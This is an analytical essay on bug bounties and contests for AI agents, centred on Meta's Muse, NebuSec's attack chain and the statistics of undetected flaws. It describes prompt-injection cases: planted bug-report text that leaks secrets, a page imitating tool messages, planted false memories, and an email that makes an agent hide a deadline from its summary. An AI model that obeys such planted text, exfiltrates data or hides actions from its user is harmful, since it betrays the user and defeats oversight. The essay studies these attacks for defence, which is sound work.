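0DIN's list of 29 products includes coding agents, browsers, business agents and general-purpose agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and others. 0DIN grades a finding by what the agent did (read, wrote or executed something it shouldn't have), the severity of the harm, how the attack reached the agent and how many products it affects. To qualify, an attack must involve private data.

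0DIN pays most for an attack that needs no unusual action by the victim and works on several companies' agents. Eddings gives the example of text planted in a bug report on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Any connected coding agent that reviewed the bug report would send the project's secrets to the attacker. A single company has less reason to pay extra for attacks that work on many companies' agents, since much of the benefit would go to its competitors. But all language models share the weakness behind prompt injection, so these attacks may be the most important to find.

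0DIN also now accepts jailbreaks only if they work for at least two kinds of forbidden content. Eddings argues that a jailbreak limited to one kind probably exploits a narrow gap in the model's training, which the maker can patch without fixing anything deeper. The rule is a reasonable way to find general weaknesses, but a narrow attack on the one thing a user cares about can still hurt that user badly.

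The arrangement differs somewhat from a typical bounty because 0DIN can judge a finding but can't fix another company's agent or authorize anyone to attack it. 0DIN also markets a vulnerability scanner to businesses, which makes it similar to iDefense and the other middlemen of the early 2000s.

### The 50% rule

OpenAI accepts a hijacking attack only if it works at least half the time. A malicious page that hijacks 10% of the agents that read it would not qualify, but if 10,000 agents read the page, it would hijack about 1,000 of them. An extra attempt takes a criminal almost no money or effort, and the 9,000 failures don't matter unless they alert somebody.

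The criminal can also try the same person repeatedly. If each malicious email has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of seven works is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. So the attack meets the rule if OpenAI measures success per person sent seven emails, but not if it measures success per email. Independence is a strong assumption, because a filter that catches the first email will probably catch an identical second one, and the user may notice the strange messages. The criminal could vary the wording to make the attempts less alike.

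The success rate is also hard to measure precisely with few trials. Ten successes in twenty trials give an observed rate of 50%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 30% to 70%. If a test requires at least ten successes in twenty trials, an attack with a true rate of 40% would pass about 24% of the time, and one with a true rate of 60% would fail about 13% of the time. Narrowing the interval to between 40% and 60% would take about a hundred trials.

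A researcher could exploit this by running several sets of trials and submitting the best one. An attack that works 40% of the time has about a 75% chance of reaching ten successes in at least one of five sets of twenty trials. OpenAI can prevent this by repeating the test itself or by asking for the record of every trial.

The rule does have a practical advantage, because a fix is much easier to check when the attack was reliable. An attack that worked half the time has only a 3% chance of failing five times in a row if the fix did nothing. For an attack that worked 10% of the time, engineers need 29 consecutive failures to bring that chance below 5%, and for one that worked 1% of the time they need about 300. A company that already receives many worthless reports has good reason to avoid this extra testing.

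But the work avoided is a poor measure of the danger to users. An attack that steals the contents of an inbox 10% of the time is much worse than one that adds an item to a shopping list 60% of the time. OpenAI could accept lower success rates for severe harms and require more evidence. Ten successes in a hundred recorded trials would give an interval of about 6% to 17% for the success rate, which is ample proof that the attack is real. Meta's offer for Muse, in Sheasha's wording, covers "successful prompt injection attempts that affect one user" and sets no minimum success rate, though Meta's staff would still have to reproduce the attack.

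### What safe harbour covers

Meta's *Terms & conditions*, as of May 2026, authorise researchers to test products in scope under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against breaking into computers. If researchers comply with the terms, Meta promises not to report them to the police or sue them, including under the copyright law against circumventing technical protections. Meta also waives its ordinary terms of service where they conflict with permitted research, and it won't sue over clear accidents or good-faith violations.

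But Meta decides "in its sole discretion" whether a researcher has complied in all respects. Researchers who are unsure about a test can ask first, and Meta tells them to if its terms don't cover it.

The permission also doesn't extend to other people's data. A researcher who comes across some by accident must stop, tell Meta what they saw and delete it. They may not use a flaw to demonstrate further risk, for example by showing that it gives access to another user's account. So someone who escapes from a Muse VM should report the escape without exploring the machine outside. This protects the people whose data is there, but it means only Meta can find out what an attacker could have reached after escaping.

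Agents complicate safe harbour because they are useful mainly on other companies' services. Meta can't authorise an attack on a shop, a bank or an email provider, and it says its terms don't permit testing of third-party websites. OpenAI similarly requires researchers to comply with the terms of service of any third party involved in tests of MCP (Model Context Protocol), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data.

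A researcher can safely test the earlier attack, in which hidden text tells Muse to steal a bank statement during a hotel search, by putting the text on their own website and letting their own agent read it. A more realistic test would put the text in a guest's review on a real booking site, since a user's agent is much more likely to go there. But the site's terms probably forbid this, and strangers' agents might read the review and obey it. Criminals can still test on the real site, while the researcher has to build an imitation, which may lack the layout or filters that determine whether the attack works there.

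If a third party takes legal action against a researcher who followed the rules, Meta promises to make it known that it had authorised the work, but it doesn't promise to pay for a lawyer. Everyone who receives a reward also automatically joins a bonus scheme with its own contract. Meta's *Hacker Plus Program* includes a class-action waiver and requires the researcher to indemnify Meta, or cover certain losses, so the researcher may end up owing Meta money.

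Researchers also worry about losing their accounts, because an automated system may not be able to distinguish someone testing an agent for a bounty from someone attacking it for profit. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to protect good-faith research from account suspensions as well as lawsuits. They wanted this protection to cover research into harmful model behaviour, which conventional security programs often exclude. Meta's waiver of its terms of service provides some of this protection, but Meta doesn't expressly promise to leave a researcher's account open. A suspension would be a serious loss for someone who also uses the account for ordinary purposes.

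Meta's limits on publication are fairly loose by comparison. Researchers must give it "reasonable time" to investigate and fix a flaw before they tell anyone else, but Meta doesn't specify how many days. Meta also reserves the right to publish their reports itself.

### Prizes as publicity

Some prize challenges look like bug bounties but are contests, because only a fixed number of people can win. In November 2026, for example, Cato Networks, a network security company, offered three prizes of $10,000 each. That capped the prize money at $30,000, and once three people had won, a fourth would have no financial reason to report a flaw. The attacks in such a contest can still be real, and the company can still learn from them.

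Contests also make good advertising. If nobody wins, the company can announce that its product withstood the challenge, regardless of how many people tried, how skilled they were or how long they spent. If somebody wins, the company can present the prize as evidence of its openness. A contest is a more serious test if the target is the product customers use, with the same settings, and the company agrees beforehand to publish the number of attempts and the successful attacks.

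Standing bounties can also serve as advertising. OpenAI's $171,925 figure made headlines, although Clubic notes that it was an illustration, not a sum OpenAI had already paid. Meta announced its $300,000 bounty in the same post that asked the public to trust Muse with their email. eWEEK reports, however, that Meta has paid one researcher the full amount.

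## What outside researchers found in Muse

The researcher who earned Meta's full $300,000 did so by bypassing an authentication check rather than escaping from a VM. Authentication is the step in which a service checks whether to trust whoever is contacting it. Meta described this flaw and four others on 2 November 2026, eight weeks after the launch. According to eWEEK, Meta had by then paid about $1.2 million for 64 valid findings, out of more than 630 submissions. This is probably the fullest account any company has given of a bounty on a consumer agent, although the figures are Meta's own and Meta chose which flaws to describe.

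### The header that outsiders could carry

Every web request carries headers, short lines of information that programs along the way can read and add to. Muse used a local proxy, a program that receives requests and passes them on. The proxy added a header to the requests it handled, and a service behind it treated requests with that header as trusted. After Meta migrated the system and added a second layer of proxies, requests from outside could carry the same header, so the service could trust them too.

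About four months before the launch, the researcher could read conversations and access tokens on VMs that Meta's employees and engineers were using to test Muse. Meta shut down the service, fixed the flaw and stopped assuming local requests were trustworthy. As eWEEK points out, Meta hasn't disclosed how many machines the flaw exposed, what the tokens allowed or whether it revoked them. Revoking them matters because fixing the service doesn't disable a token somebody has already copied. Some of the data on these test machines was probably real, because Sheasha and his colleagues had connected their own inboxes.

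A change elsewhere broke the check, so engineers who reviewed only the latest changes to the check itself would have missed the problem. This kind of error is common in large web services and has nothing to do with language models.

Meta says it pays researchers according to the worst impact its own staff can find. The $300,000 therefore suggests Meta considered this flaw about as serious as a VM escape, for which it offers the same amount. That seems right, because strong isolation between VMs doesn't help if a service in front of them lets an unauthorized user in.

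### The page that imitated a tool

Meta paid a researcher $90,000 for reporting a prompt injection, about 69% of the maximum award for an attack on one user. The researcher built a web page whose text imitated the messages that Muse's browsing tool sends to the model. After reading the page, Muse took actions that its safeguards should have blocked.

An agent can learn to distrust web pages, but it has to trust its tools to get anything done. If a browsing tool reports that a page has loaded or that a form needs one more step, the model normally acts on the report. The model receives the report and the page in the same stream of tokens, so it can mistake page text written in the tool's style for a real report. David C described this weakness, which is the only one of the five flaws that clearly depends on how language models work.

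Meta says its classifiers now detect the original attack and 100 variations of it. Criminals change the wording of an attack until something gets through, so the variations that matter most are the ones Meta's testers didn't think of. Detecting all 100 would put the miss rate below about 3%, with 95% confidence, if the variations were a random sample of the attacks that criminals will write, but they aren't.

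eWEEK also notes that Meta published no false-positive rate and no independent check of the improvement. A classifier that flagged every page on the internet would catch all 101 attacks and make Muse useless. A sturdier repair would have ordinary software enforce the blocked actions regardless of what the model thinks its tools have told it. Meta may have made such a change too, but eWEEK mentions only the classifiers.

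### The passcodes in the inbox

Another $90,000 went to a researcher who used specially formatted text to get past the filters that remove one-time passcodes from email before the agent reads it. Such filters often fail because people can write the same code in many ways, and a language model will understand most of them, including some the filter's programmer never considered.

The size of the reward makes sense, because an attacker who gets the codes might take over accounts that the user never connected to Muse. The flaw wasn't enough on its own, since the attacker would still have to make the agent look for the code and send it out. eWEEK also doesn't explain who has to supply the special formatting, which matters because an attacker rarely controls how a bank writes its emails.

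The programming mistake was ordinary, but only an agent needs this filter. A conventional email program can safely display a passcode because it won't send the code to a stranger who asks for it.

### Flaws on phones and Macs

The two remaining flaws were in the apps on users' devices. On Android, a malicious app could make Muse open an attacker's page in a web view, a browser window built into an app. This web view had privileges that an ordinary web page lacks, and the attacker's page might have obtained the web view's credentials. Meta paid $50,000. The victim would have had to install the malicious app first, which probably explains why the reward wasn't higher.

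The bounty for the Mac flaw was only $1,000. Someone who already had access to the computer could abuse Muse's automatic updates to run code with the app's privileges.

Researchers found another Mac flaw in September, which an independent analyst published on X. Malware already on the Mac could use it to send Muse's audio recordings to an outside server and compromise access to the user's account, according to Asianet Newsable's *META Stock Drops 3.4%*. *Meta Muse already has a majorly worrying zero-day security issue* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported on 22 September that Meta knew about the flaw but hadn't commented or released a patch. Meta called the risk low and later said it had fixed the problem. The published reports don't connect this flaw with the $1,000 one, though both require an attacker to get into the Mac first.

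Meta has a reasonable argument for giving such flaws a low rating, since malware on a laptop can already read files and steal the browser's logins. But a flaw that would be minor in a music player is more serious in Muse because of how much the agent can access. elbalad.news' *ثغرة خطيرة في مساعد ميتا ميوز* describes the September flaw as letting malware take control of the assistant and run it without the user's permission. The malware could then use an agent that already has access to the owner's email and other accounts and holds a good deal of information about the owner.

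### The money and the other 59 findings

About 10% of submissions were valid, and the mean reward was close to $19,000. Meta paid $531,000 for the five flaws it described, or about 44% of the total. It paid roughly $669,000 for the remaining 59, an average of about $11,300 each. Those 59 awards could include seven more of $90,000 and many small ones, or no more large awards at all.

Meta's figures for its whole bounty program offer a comparison. The 2024 figures come from *Looking back at our bug bounty program in 2024* (Meta, 2025), and the 2025 figures come from the anniversary review published in late November (Meta, 2025). The shares and means in the table are calculated from Meta's rounded totals.

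| | Submissions | Valid | Share valid | Total paid | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse, to 2 November 2026 | More than 630 | 64 | About 10% | About $1.2 million | About $19,000 |
| All Meta products, 2025 | About 13,000 | Almost 800 | About 6% | Over $4 million | About $5,000 |
| All Meta products, 2024 | Nearly 10,000 | Nearly 600 | About 6% | Over $2.3 million | About $4,000 |

The gap between 10% and 6% is too large to be due to chance but has several possible explanations. Muse's bounty began as a private program, and invited researchers probably send fewer worthless reports than the general public. Meta's totals don't separate the private period from the eight weeks after launch. Some of the most recent reports may also have been waiting for a decision, in which case the final share of valid findings would be higher.

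Bug hunters have searched Facebook for about fifteen years, so most of the easy flaws there are gone, whereas Muse was new. The wider program also pays for findings that have little to do with breaking into a system. One of the highlights of 2025 was a University of Vienna study that found a way to list huge numbers of WhatsApp accounts but collected only public information. Another was a flaw that affected Meta's Quest headsets but came from Unity, a toolkit other companies use to build games.

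Muse's bounty paid out about 30% as much as Meta's entire bounty program did in 2025, for about 8% as many valid findings. This shows that Meta was willing to pay, but not that Muse was less secure than Meta's other products or that the researchers who tested it were better.

### NebuSec's chain

In November 2026, the security company NebuSec described the most damaging published attack on the launched product. The attack combined several flaws so that one malicious web page could lead to control of a user's whole VM. TechRadar's *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* describes three stages.

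The attack began with document export. Muse creates PDFs and other documents with Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google builds Chrome. When the researchers got Muse to export their page, a flaw let them run their own code inside the container. Meta's design expects untrusted code to run there, but it meant NebuSec no longer needed the model to follow its instructions. In a prompt injection attack, the model has to follow the attacker's instructions at every step, and each step gives the model and the classifiers another chance to detect the attack.

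The hatch-safety classifiers might catch a suspicious request to export a page, but they are poorly placed to catch an attack on the browser itself. Such an attack takes effect when Chromium processes the page, whether or not the model reads it. Muse could have had this flaw even with a perfect defence against prompt injection.

Next, the researchers used a weakness in how Sentinel handled outgoing requests, which let them send the user's conversation history and stored memories to an outside server. elbalad.news adds that Muse never showed the user an approval request. TechRadar calls the weakness "previously discovered" but doesn't say who discovered it or how long Meta had known.

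At this stage NebuSec could also alter the history and memories. An attacker could use this to plant a false preference, such as a new delivery address, and Muse might act on it weeks later as if the user had asked for it. Fixing the software wouldn't necessarily remove the false memory. The six claims in Meta's design concern what an attacker can reach or send out, and none covers whether the agent's memories are still true.

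Finally, NebuSec used an automated system for generating exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) to attack the Linux kernel, escape from the container, and obtain root on the user's VM. The kernel enforces the limits on the container's root account, so an attacker who controls the kernel can ignore them. Although some system calls were blocked, evidently enough of the kernel was still reachable from the container for the attack to work.

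With one attack on the shared kernel, the researchers got root on the VM and defeated the container, the credential store and Sentinel together. They could then read login credentials that the agent itself can't access, and send out any data without Sentinel's permission. Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet, describes Muse as keeping credentials in encrypted vaults. But Muse has to decrypt a credential to use it, so encryption offers little protection from somebody who controls the machine where that happens.

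NebuSec argues that controls on the agent's behaviour aren't enough, and that credentials also need protection if a component underneath the agent fails. The chain supports this well. Muse could keep the real credentials on a separate machine that adds them to approved requests. An intruder in the VM could still misuse the connected accounts during the intrusion, but couldn't copy the credentials and use them afterwards.

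The researchers worked in a controlled environment and attacked no real users. They didn't show a VM escape or reach Meta's underlying machine or anyone else's data. It is hard to know how reassuring this is. Meta's top reward gave NebuSec a good reason to look for a VM escape, but breaking into a machine that strangers share is legally and ethically riskier than breaking into one's own VM, and a careful company might well stop at its own VM.

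NebuSec reported everything to Meta and says Meta had patched the flaws by the time of publication. Meta hadn't publicly confirmed this when the press covered the attack. TechRadar found no reports of criminals using the flaws. That is weak evidence that none did, because a victim would have seen no warning, and an intruder with root could have altered any records kept on the VM. Meta might have other records, but elbalad.news notes that nobody has said whether an attacker reached any user's data before the fixes.

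### Bank balances that belonged to nobody, or somebody

Some alarming reports about Muse came from Meta's own employees. The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent* carries a Reuters investigation based on more than two dozen internal posts. One employee had been getting fishing weather and tide reports from Muse when it added two bank balances, $2,722.58 at Capital One and $5,899.57 at Charles Schwab. He had never discussed banking with Muse and feared the balances were someone else's. Others received messages about childcare they hadn't requested and products they hadn't ordered.

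If the balances belonged to another user, Muse had failed to keep its users' data separate. Meta's spokesman, Daniel Roberts, called the cases "isolated incidents" and said many of the apparent mix-ups were hallucinations, meaning the model had made up the details. That is quite possible. The exact cents don't show that the balances were real, because a language model can invent $2,722.58 as easily as $2,700.

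Meta could settle the question by tracing where the text came from. If the employee's agent had read nothing containing the balances, and the model's output had reached the right VM, the model probably invented them. If the same balances appeared in another user's data, a leak would be much more likely. Outsiders can't make either check. A leak wouldn't require a VM escape. Text leaves the VM when the model runs, so a mistake on the machines that run the model could send one person's answer to another. The word "many" also means that some cases may not have been hallucinations.

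An employee was surprised when Muse reminded her to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A colleague discovered that Muse's default settings on Android gave it access to notifications, which can contain the text of incoming messages. Reuters reproduced this with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society. Roberts said Muse can see other apps only through permissions users explicitly grant.

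Nobody had to break Signal's encryption, because the phone decrypts a message before displaying the notification. Nobody had to defeat Muse's defences either. The access may have worked as Meta's programmers intended, so it's unclear whether reporting it would have earned a bounty, even though it could expose private messages. The same applies to Muse's sharing feature, which Meta paused after sensitive conversations became publicly discoverable, according to eWEEK.

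### How the findings bear on Meta's claims

The flaws look rather different when sorted by claim than when sorted by reward. The table lists NebuSec's stages separately because they count against different parts of the design.

| Flaw | Claim it counts against | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted header | Separation between users, but Meta fixed it before publishing the claim | Ordinary |
| Page imitating tool messages | Detection of injection, and possibly control of outgoing actions | Peculiar to AI |
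| Passcode filter | None directly; closest to secrecy of credentials | Ordinary error in a filter that only an agent needs |
| Android web view | None; the claims concern the cloud | Ordinary |
| Mac updater | None | Ordinary |
| September Mac flaw | None | Ordinary |
| NebuSec: document export | None alone | Ordinary |
| NebuSec: Sentinel weakness | Control of outgoing actions | Probably ordinary |
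| NebuSec: kernel attack | Containment, secrecy of credentials and control of outgoing actions | Ordinary |

Most of these errors would be familiar to a security engineer who had never used a language model. Prompt injection may still be a serious problem for Muse. Meta described only five of its 64 findings, and the others could include many injections. Ordinary flaws are also easier to demonstrate than injections. Mathrubhumi reports that tests before the launch found Muse vulnerable to injection and that its guardrails occasionally failed.

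But the table suggests that solving prompt injection wouldn't be enough to make agents safe. Agents make ordinary flaws more dangerous because they visit strangers' pages on the user's behalf, from a machine that holds the user's credentials. A person who opens a malicious page on a laptop has usually chosen to visit it, whereas a Muse user may have asked only for a document, and the agent may have found the page itself.

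NebuSec disproved the claims of containment, control of outgoing actions and secrecy of credentials for the version of Muse it attacked. Meta could correctly reply that the agent never saw the credentials, because code outside the container read them, but that would not help a victim. Meta's patches may have made all three claims true again, but a buyer now has to trust the patched version without knowing whether another kernel flaw would have the same effect.

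Detection is harder to judge because no researcher has published a miss rate. The imitation of tool messages got past both the classifiers and the model's training, but one success doesn't show how often attacks go undetected.

A flaw that relies on the user's approval is also hard to count as a failure of Sentinel. Asianet Newsable describes one in which the user had to ask Muse to process a malicious link and then click "allow" on a security notice from Sentinel. Meta later lowered the flaw's severity.

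The most important claim that no outsider has publicly disproved for the launched product is that it keeps users separate from each other. A researcher used the trusted header to get into other people's VMs, but only before the launch. UNN reports that Meta's own engineers found the VM escapes that the company hurried to fix before the launch. Meta has said that many of the employees' stray messages were hallucinations, but there is no other public explanation for them.

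None of the published flaws involved the payment arrangement with Link. Researchers have also published nothing about the machines that run Muse's model, which receive text from many users' VMs. An outsider did read employees' conversations with Muse. However, no one has publicly tested the limits on Meta's own access, and bounty hunters have no permitted way to find out whether employees read users' conversations.

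## What a record of few findings proves

Since Muse launched, nobody outside Meta has publicly shown that one user can reach another's data. The separation between users may work, or it may have a flaw that researchers haven't found or that somebody found without the public hearing about it. How much the lack of public findings should reassure a user depends on how likely the bounty was to get such a flaw found and disclosed.

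### Putting a number on silence

Let p be the probability, before the bounty opens, that a product has a serious flaw of some particular kind. Let d be the chance that the program would have revealed the flaw if it existed. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the probability of a flaw after the program has reported nothing:

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

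If 80 of 100 products have the flaw, p is 0.8. If d is 0.5, the bounties reveal the flaw in 40 of those 80. That leaves 60 products with a clean record, and 40 of them have the flaw. A clean record lowers the probability that a product has the flaw from 80% to only 67%. With d at 0.1 the probability is 78%, and with d at 0.9 it is 29%. It would fall below 5% only if the program revealed almost 99% of such flaws.

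For anything out of scope, d is zero and the formula leaves the 80% unchanged. Meta's bounty excludes attacks on hardware, for example, so users learn nothing about escapes through a processor flaw from its lack of findings, however long that lasts.

Nobody knows p or d for Muse with any precision. The formula is still useful because it shows that anyone who offers a clean record as proof of security is assuming d is close to 1, which others can dispute. It also helps to ask about one kind of flaw at a time. Almost any large piece of software has some serious flaw, and if p is 0.99, even an excellent bounty (d = 0.9) that finds nothing only lowers the probability to 91%. The question is more useful for VM escapes, since a company could plausibly have removed all of them.

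The public's d is also lower than the company's. Before the public hears of a flaw, a researcher has to find it and report it instead of selling it or keeping it, the company has to accept the report, and somebody has to publish it. Suppose these steps have chances of 60%, 90%, 80% and 30%. The company's d is then about 0.43 and the public's about 0.13. If neither heard of a flaw, the company could lower an estimate of 80% to 69%, but the public could lower it only to 78%. Meta has described five of its 64 valid findings in Muse, so publication may well be the least likely step, though a VM escape would be harder to keep quiet than most flaws.

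### How often two people find the same flaw

Flaws that more than one person reported can give a rough idea of d. In *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) collected 25,358 security reports on Chromium and 6,066 on Firefox, covering more than a decade. In the stable releases that ordinary people use, 8.63% of Chromium's flaws and 9.27% of Firefox's were independently reported by more than one person.

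Chromium's developers took an average of 81 days to fix a flaw in a stable release, so the 8.63% is roughly the chance that someone else would find an existing flaw within two or three months. If that chance stayed the same all year, it would add up to about a third, and a year without a finding would lower an 80% probability that a flaw exists to about 73%. But the chance isn't constant, because Atefi and colleagues found that repeat discoveries cluster in the first days after the first report, and that flaws that escape notice then can remain hidden for a long time.

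The true d may be lower than this, because somebody had already found all of these flaws, so they were probably easier to find than average. It may also be higher, because a product may have several flaws of the same kind, and researchers need to find only one of them to have something to report.

Duplicates can also help estimate how many flaws are left. If two researchers working separately each find ten flaws, and only one flaw is on both lists, each has probably found about a tenth of the flaws, which suggests a total of around 100. The estimate is crude because researchers tend to look in the same places. But a company that published its number of duplicates would give outsiders some idea of how thoroughly people had searched.

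### What researchers can't see

Anybody can read the source code of Chromium and Firefox, but researchers who attack Muse can't read Sentinel's rules or watch what happens on Meta's servers, so d is probably lower for flaws there. It isn't zero, since a researcher found the trusted-header flaw from outside. However, that flaw appeared after Meta migrated a system, and outsiders can't tell when a company does this, so they don't know when to look again.

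Outsiders also find different flaws than staff do. In Chromium, 79% of outsiders' reports concerned stable releases, compared with 50% of reports by Google staff, and the two groups differed in the kinds of memory error they reported most. This is a good reason to have both a bounty and a security team. It also means that a lack of reports from outsiders is evidence mainly about the flaws outsiders tend to find.

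Criminals may look in still other places. Atefi and colleagues identified 37 Chromium flaws and 18 Firefox flaws that attackers had exploited. The part of Firefox that attackers exploited most often appeared relatively rarely in outsiders' reports. Eighteen flaws are too few to support a strong conclusion, but they give some reason to doubt that bounty hunters and criminals look in the same places.

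Proof requirements can bring d close to zero for a class of attacks. An attack that works one time in ten doesn't qualify under OpenAI's 50% rule, so the program could receive few reports even if many such attacks exist.

A record of few findings becomes weaker evidence of security as the agent is updated. Suppose a company updates its agent every week and each update has a 2% chance of introducing a serious flaw. After 26 weeks, the chance that at least one update has done so is 1 − 0.98²⁶, or about 41%. Even if researchers searched the first version exhaustively, their results don't cover the version people now use.

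### What the rewards buy

A large reward can still be too small to justify the work. Suppose a researcher could earn $10,000 from a month of ordinary consulting and thinks a month spent on Muse would give her a 2% chance of finding a VM escape. With a $300,000 bounty, that month is worth $6,000 to her on average, and less if somebody else might report the flaw first, so she'd be better off consulting. If everyone with her skills makes the same calculation, nobody looks, and no one reports a VM escape whether or not one exists.

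Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*, found that over three years Google had paid about $580,000 for 501 flaws in its Chrome browser and Mozilla about $570,000 for 190 in Firefox, an average of around $1,200 and $3,000 per flaw. Most people who received a reward had received only one, and the income was usually less than a full-time job would pay. The programs were a bargain for the companies, partly because researchers weren't paid for searches that found nothing. The bounties accounted for 28% of the patched flaws in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's, so roughly three quarters were found in other ways.

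Better evidence comes from a natural experiment at Google. In July 2024 the company raised the maximum reward for flaws in its most sensitive systems from $31,337 to $101,010. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, used Google's internal records to compare the eighteen months before the change with the six months after it. Reports of these top-tier flaws rose from 0.33 a month (about six in total) to 3.33 a month (twenty in total).

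As of June 2024, researchers were finding one top-tier flaw every three months in Google's products. Unless Google introduced many new flaws that summer, many more already existed and researchers were finding them at a tenth of the rate they could have, so it would have been wrong to conclude from the record that few existed. Google announced a separate bounty for its cloud products in October 2024, which may explain part of the later rise in findings. But two Google programs whose reward rules hadn't changed showed no significant increase over the same period.

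Higher payments had much less effect on the total number of flaws found. Wang and colleagues estimate an elasticity of about 0.2, which means that doubling the average payment brings in roughly 20% more flaws. For top-tier flaws they estimate 7.2, but there were so few cases that the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.2 to 32. Researchers seem to have already found most of the easy flaws at the old prices, and to look for the hard ones only when the payment is high enough.

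Meta pays far more than OpenAI for reports of hijacked agents. If researchers respond to money in the same way when they attack agents, a lack of such reports would be much weaker evidence of security at OpenAI than at Meta.

The rise at Google came from fairly few people. The number of newcomers hardly changed, but a small group of them were very productive, and some veterans switched to more valuable targets. A program's d may therefore depend on whether a few dozen exceptional people happen to be interested in it.

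Researchers' interest in a bounty usually fades. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 public bounties on HackerOne and found that discoveries typically peaked within weeks of a program's launch. The rate then fell roughly as 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch. On that curve, the weekly rate after a year is about a fifth of the first week's rate.

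Maillart and colleagues attribute this decline to researchers moving to newer programs, though a company might like to present it as a sign that its product is running out of flaws. Each researcher brings particular skills to a program and finds a limited number of flaws with them. After that, the chance of finding another falls faster than the rewards rise, so the researcher does better to move to a new program. For each new program that opened in a given month, existing programs received on average about one fewer report. OpenAI has since launched its dots and raised its security rewards, so reports about Muse could well decline even if Meta fixes nothing.

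### The VM escapes before launch

When Muse launched in September 2026, the public knew of no VM escapes in it, but Meta engineers had just been through what an internal post called a "mad dash" to fix several. The public learned of this on 5 October, when 404 Media published Koebler's report.

The best-supported part of the story comes from a post of 18 September by two Meta vice-presidents and a senior director to the company's infrastructure staff. It describes "a sudden spike in reported KVM escapes" (KVM is the part of Linux that runs virtual machines). Staff reduced what agents could reach on the underlying system and restricted the network addresses that the machines could contact. As Koebler quotes the post, this work began on 27 August and lasted a "handful of weeks and weekends". Muse launched less than two weeks after the work began, so some of it probably continued while the public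 was using the product.

Koebler's most serious claim is that an ordinary Muse user could have exploited at least one of the flaws to read sensitive internal databases at Meta. He bases this on an anonymous source at the company and on internal documents and posts that he saw. The source alone claims that Meta rushed out "half-baked protections" to avoid delaying the launch, and that many senior engineers consider a massive data breach inevitable. One person's account is weak evidence of what colleagues believe, and even weaker evidence that a breach will happen. Koebler adds that a security push like this isn't necessarily unusual before a major launch.

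Meta responded that it was proud of its work to make Muse safe, secure and private. It said it had improved Muse through intensive internal testing and its bug bounty, and that this work was continuing, according to Punto Informatico's *Muse usciva dalla macchina virtuale prima del lancio*. Multiplayer.it's *Corsa contro il tempo per un bug da 300.000 dollari* adds that Meta mentioned red teaming designed for AI agents. These statements don't contradict the leaked post or settle whether a user could have reached the databases.

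At least one of the flaws was related to Januscape, a weakness that a researcher had found in KVM in early July. The article that Koebler links to describes it as 16 years old. KVM's source code is public and many companies depend on it, so during those 16 years its users had far better reasons for confidence than Muse's users have now, but KVM still contained this flaw.

It is unclear whether the episode should raise or lower an estimate of p. Meta fixed the escapes its engineers knew about and gave agents less to attack, which lowers the probability that another exists. But finding several escapes within a few weeks also suggests that escapes were fairly common, which raises it. Someone inside Meta could judge which effect is stronger by looking at how the flaws arose and how long the engineers searched afterwards without finding more. Users can't check either of these, and the lack of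 VM escapes reported through the bounty since the launch doesn't make up for this, because some researchers will stop at their own VM for legal reasons.

### Failures that only staff could report

Employees reported stray messages and unfamiliar bank balances. If any of these were real leaks rather than hallucinations, a bounty would probably have missed them, because bounty hunters look for flaws by attacking a system, and nobody was attacking anything when these leaks happened.

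Suppose Muse sends one person's text to another once in every 100,000 conversations. If a thousand researchers have 50 conversations each, there is only a 39% chance that any of them will see it happen. Whoever did see it couldn't make it happen again, so the report would probably fail triage. If users have a million conversations a day, Muse would make ten such mistakes a day on average.

The employees could compare their experiences through internal posts, which together formed a pattern that Reuters could report. A user who gets one strange message has no way to find the others. The public knows about the escapes and the stray messages because somebody at Meta showed internal posts to a journalist, and no change to the bounty's scope or rewards would have had the same effect.

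### Contests count the failures

A bounty's record doesn't include the total number of attempted attacks, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate. Meta has published how many reports it received about Muse, but nobody knows how many attacks researchers tried and gave up on without writing to the company. When a contest runs on the organiser's own platform, the organiser can record every attempt and calculate the rate.

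Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh security company that tests models for several of the big developers, runs the largest public contests on AI agents. It built them with those developers, the UK government's AI Security Institute, and the institute's American counterpart, CAISI (called the US AI Safety Institute at the time of the first contest).

| | Agent Red Teaming Challenge | Indirect Prompt Injection Arena |
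|---|---|---|
| Date | 8 March to 6 April 2025 | Three weeks in late 2025 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Published success rate | 12.7% of sessions | 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts, depending on the model |

In the first contest, participants tried to make agents with simulated tools break their rules, for example by revealing another patient's medical records. They eventually succeeded against every model on every type of forbidden behaviour. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that text planted in outside data worked in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for instructions typed directly to the agent. The 27.1% figure is more relevant to consumer agents, because the attacker is a stranger who can't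 type to the agent.

The overall rate of 12.7% is a share of user sessions, and a participant could make several attempts in one session. Dividing successes by attempts gives about 3.4%. Both figures are correct, but a company could make the same agent look nearly four times as safe by reporting the smaller one.

The second contest dealt only with planted text and set a harder task. The attack had to make the agent do something harmful and, in most scenarios, keep the agent's final answer from revealing it. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email, and a marketing message contains instructions to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the answer hid it.

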